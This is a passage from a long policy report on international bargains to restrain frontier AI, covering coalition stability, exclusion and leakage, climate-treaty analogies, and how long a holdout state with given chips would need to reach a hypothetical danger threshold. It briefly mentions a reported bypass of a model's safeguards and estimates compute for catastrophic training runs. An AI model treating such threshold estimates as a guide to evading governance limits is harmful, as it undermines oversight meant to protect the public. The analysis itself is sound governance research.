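Anthropic deliberately tried to limit access to Mythos Preview. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 50 partners in early April 2026. On June 2 it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* report that the new partners were in countries friendly to the United States, such as Japan, France and India.

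Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. It still offers the successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

Within days of the first release, Indian payment companies including Razorpay and Pine Labs were pressing Anthropic for early access, as Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported. A coalition would hope for this reaction. Officials in Beijing instead resented the refusal, feared that Mythos would become a weapon against them, and drafted retaliatory measures in case Washington acted first, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The refusal may not have fully worked, either. O'Brien (2026), in *China may have accessed Mythos*, relayed a report that the White House suspected a group linked to China of having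 gained access to the model.

In the second case, access to AI models was withdrawn faster than any other benefit on the list could be. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, though Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all its customers.

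The exclusion was also blunt. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not check the nationality of everyone using shared cloud systems. Allies got no special treatment. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access without notice. The government then relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

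Excluded firms and governments looked for substitutes. The Chinese developer Z.ai released a new open model, saying that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day. Gordon (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Japan was considering OpenAI for its cyberdefence and that a South Korean founder had called for self-reliance. French politicians wanted more support for Mistral, the leading European developer. A European Commission spokesman called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

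The loss was small for most users. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 and still available, and that open models were only months behind. Cheaper models were also good enough for most work. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, against $50 for Fable 5. The paper predicted that the damage would grow only if the restrictions lasted and the gap between American models and the alternatives widened. The cutoff was therefore a weak test of whether a coalition could exclude holdouts, because a coalition would have to withhold something that nobody else was selling.

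### Would a coalition carry out the threat?

A coalition must be willing, as well as able, to withhold a benefit. Supplying latecomers would cost little, so each refusal loses a sale and saves almost nothing. Some companies accept such losses. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had put national security ahead of its near-term profit by barring Chinese-owned firms. Governments have been less consistent. According to AI Frontiers, the United States let Nvidia sell some chips to China because the market was so important.

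Exclusion can also hurt the party that imposes it. The June order applied to foreign researchers at American laboratories, and AI Frontiers predicted that the government would back down partly because Anthropic could not develop new models without them. The countries cut off from American AI also include some of its suppliers, such as the Netherlands for chipmaking machines and South Korea for components. A coalition would harm itself by excluding a holdout that controls part of its supply chain.

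Humanitarian objections would also make some benefits hard to withhold. A government might deny a holdout a logistics system without much protest at home, but denying the holdout's citizens a cancer drug would be far harder to defend, especially if they had no say in refusing the bargain. A coalition would probably exempt medicines, and perhaps food and disaster relief, which would remove from *E* some of the benefits that people value most.

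Members also have selfish reasons to make exceptions. Dennis and colleagues observe that AI which blocks cyberattacks or spots new epidemics in one country protects its neighbours, and that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China because a collision in orbit would harm both. Withholding anything that lowers shared risks endangers the members themselves, so it gives them little leverage over holdouts.

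A coalition would also have to stop its own members from reselling access to holdouts. A member that resells keeps all the proceeds, while the coalition's threat against holdouts weakens for everyone. The resellers who supplied Claude to Chinese laboratories did so for money, and a member government might do it for oil or votes. The more members there are, the less each one loses by reselling.

The opposite worry may be more serious, because a coalition that can withdraw a benefit from a holdout can also withdraw it from a loyal member. Dennis and colleagues warned in 2025 that leading states could break their promises and leave countries that had relied on them worse off than before. In June 2026, American allies saw how that might happen. If a state expects a one-in-three chance of losing its access despite keeping its side of the bargain, an *E* of 10 is worth only about 6.7 to it, which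 is the point at which the state in the worked case becomes indifferent.

Several members could host the verified systems, so that no single government could switch them off. But each extra host is another place from which someone could steal the weights. Guaranteeing access for members therefore partly conflicts with reliably excluding holdouts, and a coalition that wants wide membership may have to accept more leakage.

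### What raises leakage over time

For any one product, λ tends to rise towards 1. Chips and training methods become more efficient, so matching a given capability costs less each year. Copied answers and leaked designs accumulate, and nobody can take them back. Exclusion speeds this up by giving the excluded a reason to invest in substitutes. China did so after the chip controls of 2022, and French politicians and a South Korean founder urged the same in June 2026.

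The overall lag does not have to shrink, because the leaders keep advancing while the followers copy them. It may even be growing for Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave them as much as nine months behind. In *2028*, Anthropic claims that stricter enforcement could give American models a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic also notes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, which would slow their spread to everyone else.

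A coalition could maintain an exclusive benefit by producing new goods faster than the old ones leak. But the companies that do this today are building ever more capable general AI, which members of the bargain would have given up. Members would have to keep improving their verified systems without it, while holdouts, having accepted no restraint, could use any available method to catch up.

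## How many join, with and without exclusive benefits

A state deciding whether to join the bargain also has to guess what other states will do. Each new member makes free-riders safer, which gives the remaining states a reason to stay out, but it may also give them a reason to join by adding to what the coalition can offer. The size of the coalition depends on which effect is stronger.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

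The standard test of whether a coalition is stable comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), which studies industries where some firms form a cartel to keep prices high and the rest do not. Every firm benefits from the higher price, but outsiders benefit more because they don't have to limit their output. A cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving (*internal stability*) and no outsider would gain by joining (*external stability*). With a finite number of identical firms, there is always at least one stable cartel.

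A stable coalition can still be tiny. In the 1990s economists applied the same tests to pollution treaties, where outsiders also benefit from members' pollution cuts. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource and no outside authority can enforce the terms. He reached this result both in a model where countries decide once and in one where they interact repeatedly. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) reviewed later models in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and put the typical stable coalition at two or three countries.

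Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, describes a "small coalition paradox" in climate treaties. Two countries can both gain by agreeing to cut emissions further than either would alone. As more countries join, the members take more of the damage into account and require deeper cuts from each other, so leaving becomes more tempting. In his simple model, ten identical countries end up in five separate pairs, and their average carbon price is a fifth of what would be best for all ten.

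### Twenty states

An example with invented numbers shows that the bargain has the same problem. Suppose 20 identical states could accept restraint. Each state that accepts loses *C* = 3.5 and makes every state, including itself, safer by an amount worth *b* = 1. If all 20 accept, each gains 20 − 3.5 = 16.5. But a state acting alone would lose 3.5 and gain only 1, so no state goes first.

In a coalition of *k* states, each member gets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*, so restraint benefits the members only if there are at least four. With four, each gets 0.5. If one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing their restraint, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing. All four therefore stay. A fifth state would get 1.5 as a member but already gets 4 as an outsider, so it doesn't join.

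The 20 states together then get 66, a fifth of the 330 they would get if all accepted restraint. Nearly all of the 66 goes to the 16 outsiders.

In this example, the stable number of members is *C*/*b* rounded up to a whole number, which produces the paradox that more states join when cooperation would gain them less. If *b* were 0.2, 18 states would join, but even full cooperation would leave each state just 0.5 better off. If *b* were 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 26.5 to each state, but only three would join. When each state's restraint does a lot of good, a few states are enough to make a coalition worth keeping, and the others can leave the restraint to them.

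### Adding an exclusive benefit

Now add an exclusive benefit *E* with leakage λ. A state that leaves saves the 3.5 but loses the 1 that its own restraint was worth to it and the part of *E* that doesn't leak. It stays if

(1 − λ)*E* ≥ *C* − *b* = 2.5

This is the earlier inequality with *b* in place of *rD*, and without a penalty or a chance of a decisive lead. It does not depend on the number of members, so if it holds for one state, it holds for all, and all 20 join.

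With *E* at 4, the coalition keeps all 20 members until leakage passes 37.5%, then falls to one. A leaky benefit can therefore produce a smaller coalition than no benefit. This happens because, with a benefit of 4, one state gains from restraint even if no other state accepts it, and the others would rather leave restraint to that state.

That result assumes that one state could produce verified AI as good as 20 could, which is unlikely because a larger coalition has more money to build verified systems and more people to check their specifications. Suppose instead that *E* rises by 0.25 with each member, so it is worth 5 to every member when all 20 have joined. Without leakage, a member does at least as well by staying once 0.25*k* ≥ 2.5, so the tipping point is ten members. The tenth member is indifferent, and every state after that gains by joining. At full membership, each state gets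 21.5 and would get only 19 if it left.

A coalition of fewer than ten states shrinks. In a group of nine, each member gets 7.75 and could get 8 by leaving. States keep leaving until three remain, and they stop there because two would not find restraint worthwhile on their own. So the same 20 states, with the same interests, can form a coalition of three or of 20, depending on what they expect of one another.

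Leakage affects the two cases differently:

| Leakage | Members if *E* is fixed at 4 | Tipping point if *E* grows with membership |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 25% | 20 | 13 |
| 40% | 1 | 16 |
| 50% | 1 | 19 |
| 60% | 1 | None; only three join |

When the benefit grows with membership, a coalition that already has all 20 states can survive leakage of up to about 53%. But leakage well below that level makes the coalition much harder to start. At 40% leakage, each member of a 15-state coalition would still do better by leaving. The lag between open and closed AI models suggests that leakage could easily be that high.

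### Treaties that shut outsiders out

The best-known treaty to withhold a benefit from non-members is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members.

*Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) explains how the ban changed countries' incentives. Once enough countries limit CFCs, exporters want to make the substitutes, and once enough exporters make them, importing countries want to give up CFCs as well. Joining becomes more attractive as membership grows, as in the 20-state case with a growing benefit. The negotiators also set the treaty's minimum number of members with the tipping point in mind.

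Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the dates on which governments ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate how much their decisions influenced one another. If free-riding had dominated, each ratification would have given other governments a reason to wait. Barrett and Dannenberg report that Wagner instead found that early members caused others to join because of the trade restriction. The estimate depends on a model of how governments choose when to join, but it is much better evidence of the restriction's effect than the treaty's success alone.

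Oil tankers are a second case. For more than 50 years, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, which was cheap in theory but very hard to monitor. In the 1970s they switched to the MARPOL treaty, which requires tankers to keep oil separate from ballast water. The equipment was expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry. But ports could easily check for it and turn away ships without it, and owners wanted ships that could enter most ports. Nearly all tankers now comply.

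The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set national emission limits but had no agreed way to enforce them. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and Japan stayed out of its second phase.

Verified AI resembles the tanker standard more than the CFC substitutes. It would probably cost more and do less than the technology it replaces, and its main advantage is that others can check it. But a tanker is useless without ports, while a state with its own chips and engineers could still benefit from the AI it builds even if a coalition shut it out of many markets.

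### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposed using exclusion on a much larger scale. Members of his climate club would each keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so it applies to goods regardless of how much pollution their production caused.

He tested this in a model of the world economy with 15 countries and regions, four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a ton, tariffs of 3% or more captured all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, capturing them required a tariff of about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in.

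In one of his examples, all other high-income countries have joined at a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside it. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. About a third of that difference comes from avoiding other countries' tariffs, and most of the rest comes from imposing its own tariff on countries that stay out.

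The most useful result for the bargain is that asking less of members can achieve more. With medium tariffs, a target of $100 produced a lower average carbon price across the world than a target of $50, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff. Similarly, suppose that in the 20-state example a looser limit on AI costs each member 2 instead of 3.5, and each member's restraint is worth 0.8 to every state instead of 1. Full membership then gives each state 14 from restraint rather than 16.5, but a fixed exclusive benefit of 4 keeps everyone in until leakage passes 70%, up from 37.5%. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, also found that coalitions can be large, and can grow, when members cooperate only partially.

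An AI coalition has less room than a climate club to weaken its terms to attract members. Making half the emissions cuts still does some good, but an AI limit that lets members build a catastrophic system would be nearly worthless, however many states joined.

Coalition members also have more reason to carry out a threat of tariffs than a threat to withhold AI. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff raises the income of the countries that impose it. A coalition that refuses to supply AI to a holdout, by contrast, gives up a sale.

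The weakest part of the proposal is its assumption that outsiders won't retaliate. Nordhaus would change trade law to forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reply that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because fear of retaliation is what keeps countries from imposing tariffs. In their model, if outsiders can retaliate, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A government that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining will therefore find it safer to stay out.

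They also object that Nordhaus's results hide the problem of how a coalition gets started. He counts a coalition as stable only if no *group* of countries could do better by changing sides together, and he uses a computer search to find such coalitions. The three-member outcome in the 20-state example fails that test, since the other 17 states would all gain by joining together. But the search doesn't explain how real governments would coordinate that.

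### Experiments on exclusion

Barrett and Dannenberg have run laboratory experiments on whether people can make that move. In their 2015 study, 300 German students played for money in groups of five. The main groups voted four times on which of two games to play, and played the winning game for five rounds after each vote.

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Contributing cost a player 5 tokens and gave everyone in the group 2, so holding back always paid more. The second was a tipping game, in which players who held back got nothing from other people's contributions (zero leakage, in this report's terms), so contributing paid more once enough others did it.

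In one version of the tipping game, full cooperation paid each player 10 tokens, the same as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first vote, 57% of players chose the tipping game, and in the last vote 91% did. Every group had switched to it by the second vote, and all of them then reached full cooperation.

The other version is closer to the bargain, because its tipping game paid only 8 tokens for full cooperation, so players had to give up the ideal outcome for one they could sustain. The share choosing the tipping game rose from only 11% in the first vote to 51% in the last, and ten of the 20 groups never tried it. In the prisoner's dilemma, contributions fell from 62% at the start to 5% in the final round. Groups that cooperated somewhat better there were *less* likely to leave it, so their partial success cost them money. Voluntary AI pledges could have the same effect if they work just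 well enough to make a stricter agreement look unnecessary.

Trying both games before voting helped some groups. Barrett and Dannenberg had 20 new groups do this, and 15 chose the 8-token tipping game in at least one of their two votes. But the five groups that had failed to coordinate in the trial never chose it.

The 2019 experiment tested trade restrictions more directly, although the instructions never mentioned trade. Groups of five could keep trade separate from a public good or link the two. If they linked them, contributors traded freely with one another, but contributors and non-contributors lost the gains from trading with each other. The loss fell on both sides to account for retaliation. In some groups, one vote was enough to link the two, as when a few countries impose tariffs on their own initiative. In others, linking took as many votes as the tipping point (three or four out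 of five), and those who voted for it had to contribute.

In the last of the five phases, the 20 groups in each condition behaved as follows:

| Votes needed to link | Gains from trade | Groups that linked | Contributions if linked | Contributions if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Large | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| Three | Large | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| One | Small | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| Four | Small | 75% | 100% | 25% |

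Cooperation was much higher after exclusion in every condition. Some of the difference may reflect which groups chose exclusion. The near-perfect scores in the groups that needed several votes are due in large part to the rule that bound those who voted for linking, though a treaty would use the same rule.

When one vote was enough to link, groups tried linking sooner and failed more often. With small gains from trade, all 20 of these groups linked in the first phase that allowed it, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. In 15 of 18 cases of failure, the group either kept failing or gave up on linking. When four votes were needed, only 40% of groups linked at first, but those groups succeeded.

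These experiments, in which students played for a few euros, are weak evidence of how governments would behave. The five players in each group were equal, knew the exact payoffs, and could not win anything like a decisive military lead. The experiments are better evidence about when a coalition should start excluding others. If it starts before it has enough members, it may fail in a way that discourages a second attempt.

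### Terms of entry

A *minimum-participation clause* reduces that risk because the agreement binds nobody until a set number of states have ratified it. In the 20-state example with a growing benefit and 25% leakage, the clause might require 14 members, just above the tipping point. A state that signs loses nothing if too few others follow, and is better off as a member than as an outsider if enough do.

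A clause that delays restraint until enough states have signed works less well without an exclusive benefit. In principle, the 20 states could agree that restraint starts only when all of them have signed. Each would then choose between 16.5 and nothing, and all would sign. But if 19 had signed and one refused, the 19 would each get 15.5 by going ahead without it. The last state can foresee this and wait for them to drop the clause. With an exclusive benefit, a clause set just above the tipping point doesn't depend on a threat to abandon restraint, because every remaining state wants to join once the clause is met.

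The wait is also dangerous with an AI treaty. Until enough parties join for the treaty to take effect, every signatory can keep building unrestricted systems, and some may speed up to get as far as possible before the limit applies.

Another remedy is *issue linkage*, which combines an agreement that states are tempted to free-ride on with one whose benefits only members get. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe issue linkage and payments between countries as probably the most popular proposals for enlarging coalitions. The bargain already links safety to AI access in this way. If verified AI proves too weak or too easy for outsiders to get, the coalition could add trade terms or security guarantees. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, adding trade works only if an outsider would lose more than it gains by free-riding.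 If the threat to withhold trade fails, everyone may lose the trade as well.

Payments can also bring in more members, as Carraro and Siniscalco found, but only if the members can commit to staying. In the 20-state example, a fifth state would lose 2.5 by joining the four-member coalition, while the original four would gain 4 between them, enough to compensate it. After paying that compensation, each of the four would have 0.875, but could get 4 by leaving if the rest stayed.

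Arguments over how to divide the gains can also break up a coalition. In an example from Nordhaus, three countries have 300 to share and decide by majority. They first agree on 100 each, but two of them can then vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. A new majority can overturn any division. A bargain that lets stakeholders negotiate over the specifications for AI, as Dalrymple's design does, could be unstable in the same way.

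All these results assume that a state thinking of leaving expects the other members to stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe models of *farsighted* stability, in which a state also considers who might follow it out. In the original example, with no exclusive benefit, a member of an eight-state coalition gets 4.5. If it left, others would leave too, until only the stable coalition of four remained, and it would then get 4, so it stays. The same reasoning makes coalitions of 12, 16 and all 20 states stable.

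The full coalition holds only as long as each government believes that its departure would set off others. Full membership is worth 16.5 to each state, while leaving is worth 16 if three others follow and 19 if the other 19 stay. A fee for leaving would make the coalition less dependent on beliefs about what others will do, and Grabisch and colleagues found that exit costs can make the stable coalition larger.

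### From climate to AI

No climate model was built for a bargain over AI, and three of the assumptions behind most of these results fit it badly.

Many of the models treat all countries as identical, but in AI a few states have most of the capability, which makes small coalitions less of a problem. In Nordhaus's simple model, when countries differ in size, each pairs with the one nearest to it in size, so the largest joins the second largest. He suggests the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China may have been such a pair. A similar pair in AI would cover most of the frontier, although 18 of 20 states would still be outside.

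Large coalitions can also achieve less than their size suggests. Grabisch and colleagues cite a model of unequal countries in which big stable coalitions formed only if they included countries that contribute little. A hundred states with no AI to restrain could likewise sign an AI treaty. Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, found a better result for space debris, using 12 spacefaring nations of very different sizes that could pay one another. The best stable coalition had six members, the three that launched most and the three that launched least. It removed 46% as many dead satellites from orbit as all 12 would have together.

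Designers can set terms that allow for such differences. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes later deadlines and lower tariffs for developing countries with low emissions, and no concessions for the largest emitters. An AI coalition could similarly ask little of states without data centres and pressure only those with them.

The models also add up each country's contribution. This is reasonable for carbon dioxide, since a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from. But if four states refrain from building dangerous AI and a fifth builds it, the four may have only delayed it. Their restraint is then worth much less to everyone else than the sum of four contributions, so there is less to free-ride on, and nothing at all if a single refuser ruins the result.

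The third assumption probably weakens the comparison most. A country that stays out of a climate treaty saves money, but it gains nothing from being the only one outside. A sole holdout from the AI bargain may be the only state still working on unrestricted AI, and so have no rivals in developing it.

In the 20-state example with a growing benefit and no leakage, a bargain among all 20 states was stable. That changes if the states outside share equally a chance of a decisive lead worth 3 in total (a 6% chance of a lead worth 50). If two states are outside, each expects 1.5 from the race, and either would do better by joining. But if only one is outside, it expects the whole 3. It gets 22 by staying out and would get 21.5 by joining, so it refuses.

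The coalition therefore settles at 19 of the 20 states. That would be a great success for a climate treaty, but under this bargain the one state outside could build the system the other 19 gave up.

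## How much capability outside the bargain breaks it

Whether one remaining state could build that system depends on its chips, its researchers and how much time it has. Its share of the world's AI industry matters much less, because of the kind of good the coalition is trying to supply.

### Total effort and the weakest contributor

In a chapter of the International Task Force's *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by how countries' contributions combine. Some, like a stable climate, depend on total effort, so one country's refusal makes the outcome slightly worse. Others, like disease eradication, depend on the weakest contributor. A disease that survives in one country can spread back to all of them, so a single failure undoes the whole attempt.

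The campaign against smallpox succeeded on these terms. It cost about $100 million more than ordinary control, spread over roughly ten years, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, it nearly failed. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to get rid of it, because it could then stop vaccinating, and richer countries could help if it lacked the means. The bargain lacks this advantage because its last holdout has an especially strong reason to stay out.

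Stabilization is closer to eradicating a disease than to cutting emissions, but while one infected village could have restarted smallpox, a state with a few dozen chips probably can't train a catastrophic AI today. The *danger threshold* is the capability at which a single project outside the bargain can cause a catastrophe or gain a decisive advantage. A holdout below it does limited harm, but one that crosses it can ruin the bargain, even if it owns a tiny fraction of the world's chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that works on ways to halt superintelligence, argues that one careless project outside an agreement would cancel out every member's sacrifice.

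### How long a holdout needs

Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which gives a rough way to estimate how far a holdout is from the threshold:

time = operations needed ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that training achieves. Analysts usually count chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

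Suppose the danger threshold corresponds to a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, though nobody knows the real number. A holdout with 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations a second, so it would need about 7.9 years to finish the run. With 100,000 chips it would need less than ten months.

That calculation assumes training methods never improve. Suppose instead that efficiency doubles every year, so that an operation next year accomplishes as much as two do now, and that the holdout can apply each improvement as it goes. The 10,000 chips then need about 2.7 years. More generally, a job that would take *N* years with today's methods takes

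ln(1 + *N* ln *g*) ÷ ln *g*

years if efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year. A holdout that had to settle on its methods before starting would be slower. With efficiency doubling yearly, it would do best to wait about two and a half years and then train for 17 months, or 3.9 years in all.

Here is how long it takes to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations with different numbers of chips and different yearly gains:

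| Chips | No gains | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6.8 months | 5.4 months |
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000 | 79 years | 5.8 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 16 | 4,950 years | 11.7 years | 7.8 years | 4.1 years |

If methods don't improve, a holdout with a tenth of the chips takes ten times as long to reach a given capability. If efficiency triples every year, having a tenth of the chips delays the holdout by at most about 2.1 years, and if efficiency grows tenfold every year, the delay is at most one year. A coalition that keeps chips from holdouts but lets research continue therefore gains less time than it might expect.

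A real project would probably take longer than the formula suggests, because it also needs electricity, engineers who can make thousands of chips work together, and computing power for experiments and failed runs. But a holdout that can still buy chips would speed up as it added them, and one that steals a finished model's weights doesn't need to train anything.

### How fast training gets cheaper

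The yearly gain is the most important number in the table after the threshold itself, and estimates of it disagree badly. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval of five to 14 months), a gain of 2.8 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a gain of about threefold a year, based on the cost of using open models after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

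Other recent estimates are higher. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined the least computation that any model from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each level of capability. That minimum fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages across the levels. The post forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from two-fold to 200-fold.

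In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho collected estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, but he admitted that it might change from one day to the next.

These figures may not apply to an isolated holdout. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data and from distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the training computation. But a holdout can distill a stronger model only if one exists, and if the coalition stopped before anyone had built a dangerous system, there would be no model of that level to copy.

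Some efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Much of the measured progress could therefore come from laboratories using a few good ideas at larger and larger scales, which a holdout with a fixed stock of chips can't do. Ho warns that this evidence comes from small runs and that the researchers extrapolated it very far.

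So threefold a year may be too fast for a holdout that has to work out for itself how to reach the threshold, while tenfold or more is plausible for one that only has to match what a member has already built. AI that does AI research could make both guesses wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A holdout could keep using such systems for research after members had stopped.

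### Who has the chips

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The 10,000 chips in the first example are about 0.06% of that, and 100,000 are about 0.6%. A coalition could control more than 99% of the world's AI chips and still face a holdout that could reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations in less than a year.

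According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. A middle power with only 1% of Stanford HAI's total of about 17.1 million H100-equivalents would have 171,000, enough to do 10<sup>27</sup> operations in under six months with today's methods. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will hold about 15% of the world's capacity, Europe 5%, and other countries outside the United States 11%, so there would be many more such holdouts to worry about.

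Shares of computing power can mislead, as China's position shows. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own chips and has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, enough to do 10<sup>27</sup> operations in just under a year without any gains in efficiency. Epoch AI expects it to have the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028, which would cut the time to less than seven months.

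Export controls have kept China far behind in total AI computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. This gap makes it harder for China to win a race, but it does less to keep China below a fixed danger threshold, because 4% of a very large amount of computing power can be enough to reach it.

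Official figures also miss chips that cross borders illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI notes that these figures exclude computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

Ownership is even more concentrated among firms. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Stanford HAI's total is about right, they own an average of more than two million H100-equivalents each. Any of them has enough hardware to be a holdout on its own, provided a government allows it.

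### The limits in the draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from the MIRI group, is the fullest attempt to turn this reasoning into rules. Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

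At the speed assumed above, someone with an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would take about 18 days to train a small model that reaches the monitoring threshold, but about five years to train a forbidden one.

The ban is strict enough that nobody could train an equal of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, in the same way. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once one exists, a coalition has to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

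If the danger threshold is at 10<sup>27</sup>, a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> leaves a thousandfold margin. Efficiency gains of threefold a year would use up that margin in a little over six years, and tenfold gains would use it up in three. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last for decades if necessary, so they would also ban research that makes training more efficient. They point out that at threefold a year, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and no government could decently monitor those.

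They worry more about sudden jumps in efficiency than about the average rate of progress. By the estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A holdout that made a similar discovery could cross the threshold before a coalition had time to lower its limits. The draft does let its technical body change the limits immediately, for 30 days, unless the governing council objects.

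The agreement's planners say the danger comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", so they are not reassured that old chips will soon be a small fraction of a growing total. The weakest-contributor logic leads to the same conclusion. Time does help the coalition a little against a holdout that can no longer buy chips. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the holdout's useful stock to shrink. It thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the loss.

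That view fits a gain of two- or threefold a year for a state with 1,000 chips, but looks optimistic at tenfold. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the research, so a few who moved to a holdout could noticeably speed up its work.

### How far members can fall behind

The coalition's *lead* is the time a holdout needs to reach the capability the coalition has now. A shrinking lead could alarm the coalition even if the holdout is years from causing a catastrophe, because a holdout that overtakes the members may gain a decisive advantage over them. Members who see this coming may give up restraint.

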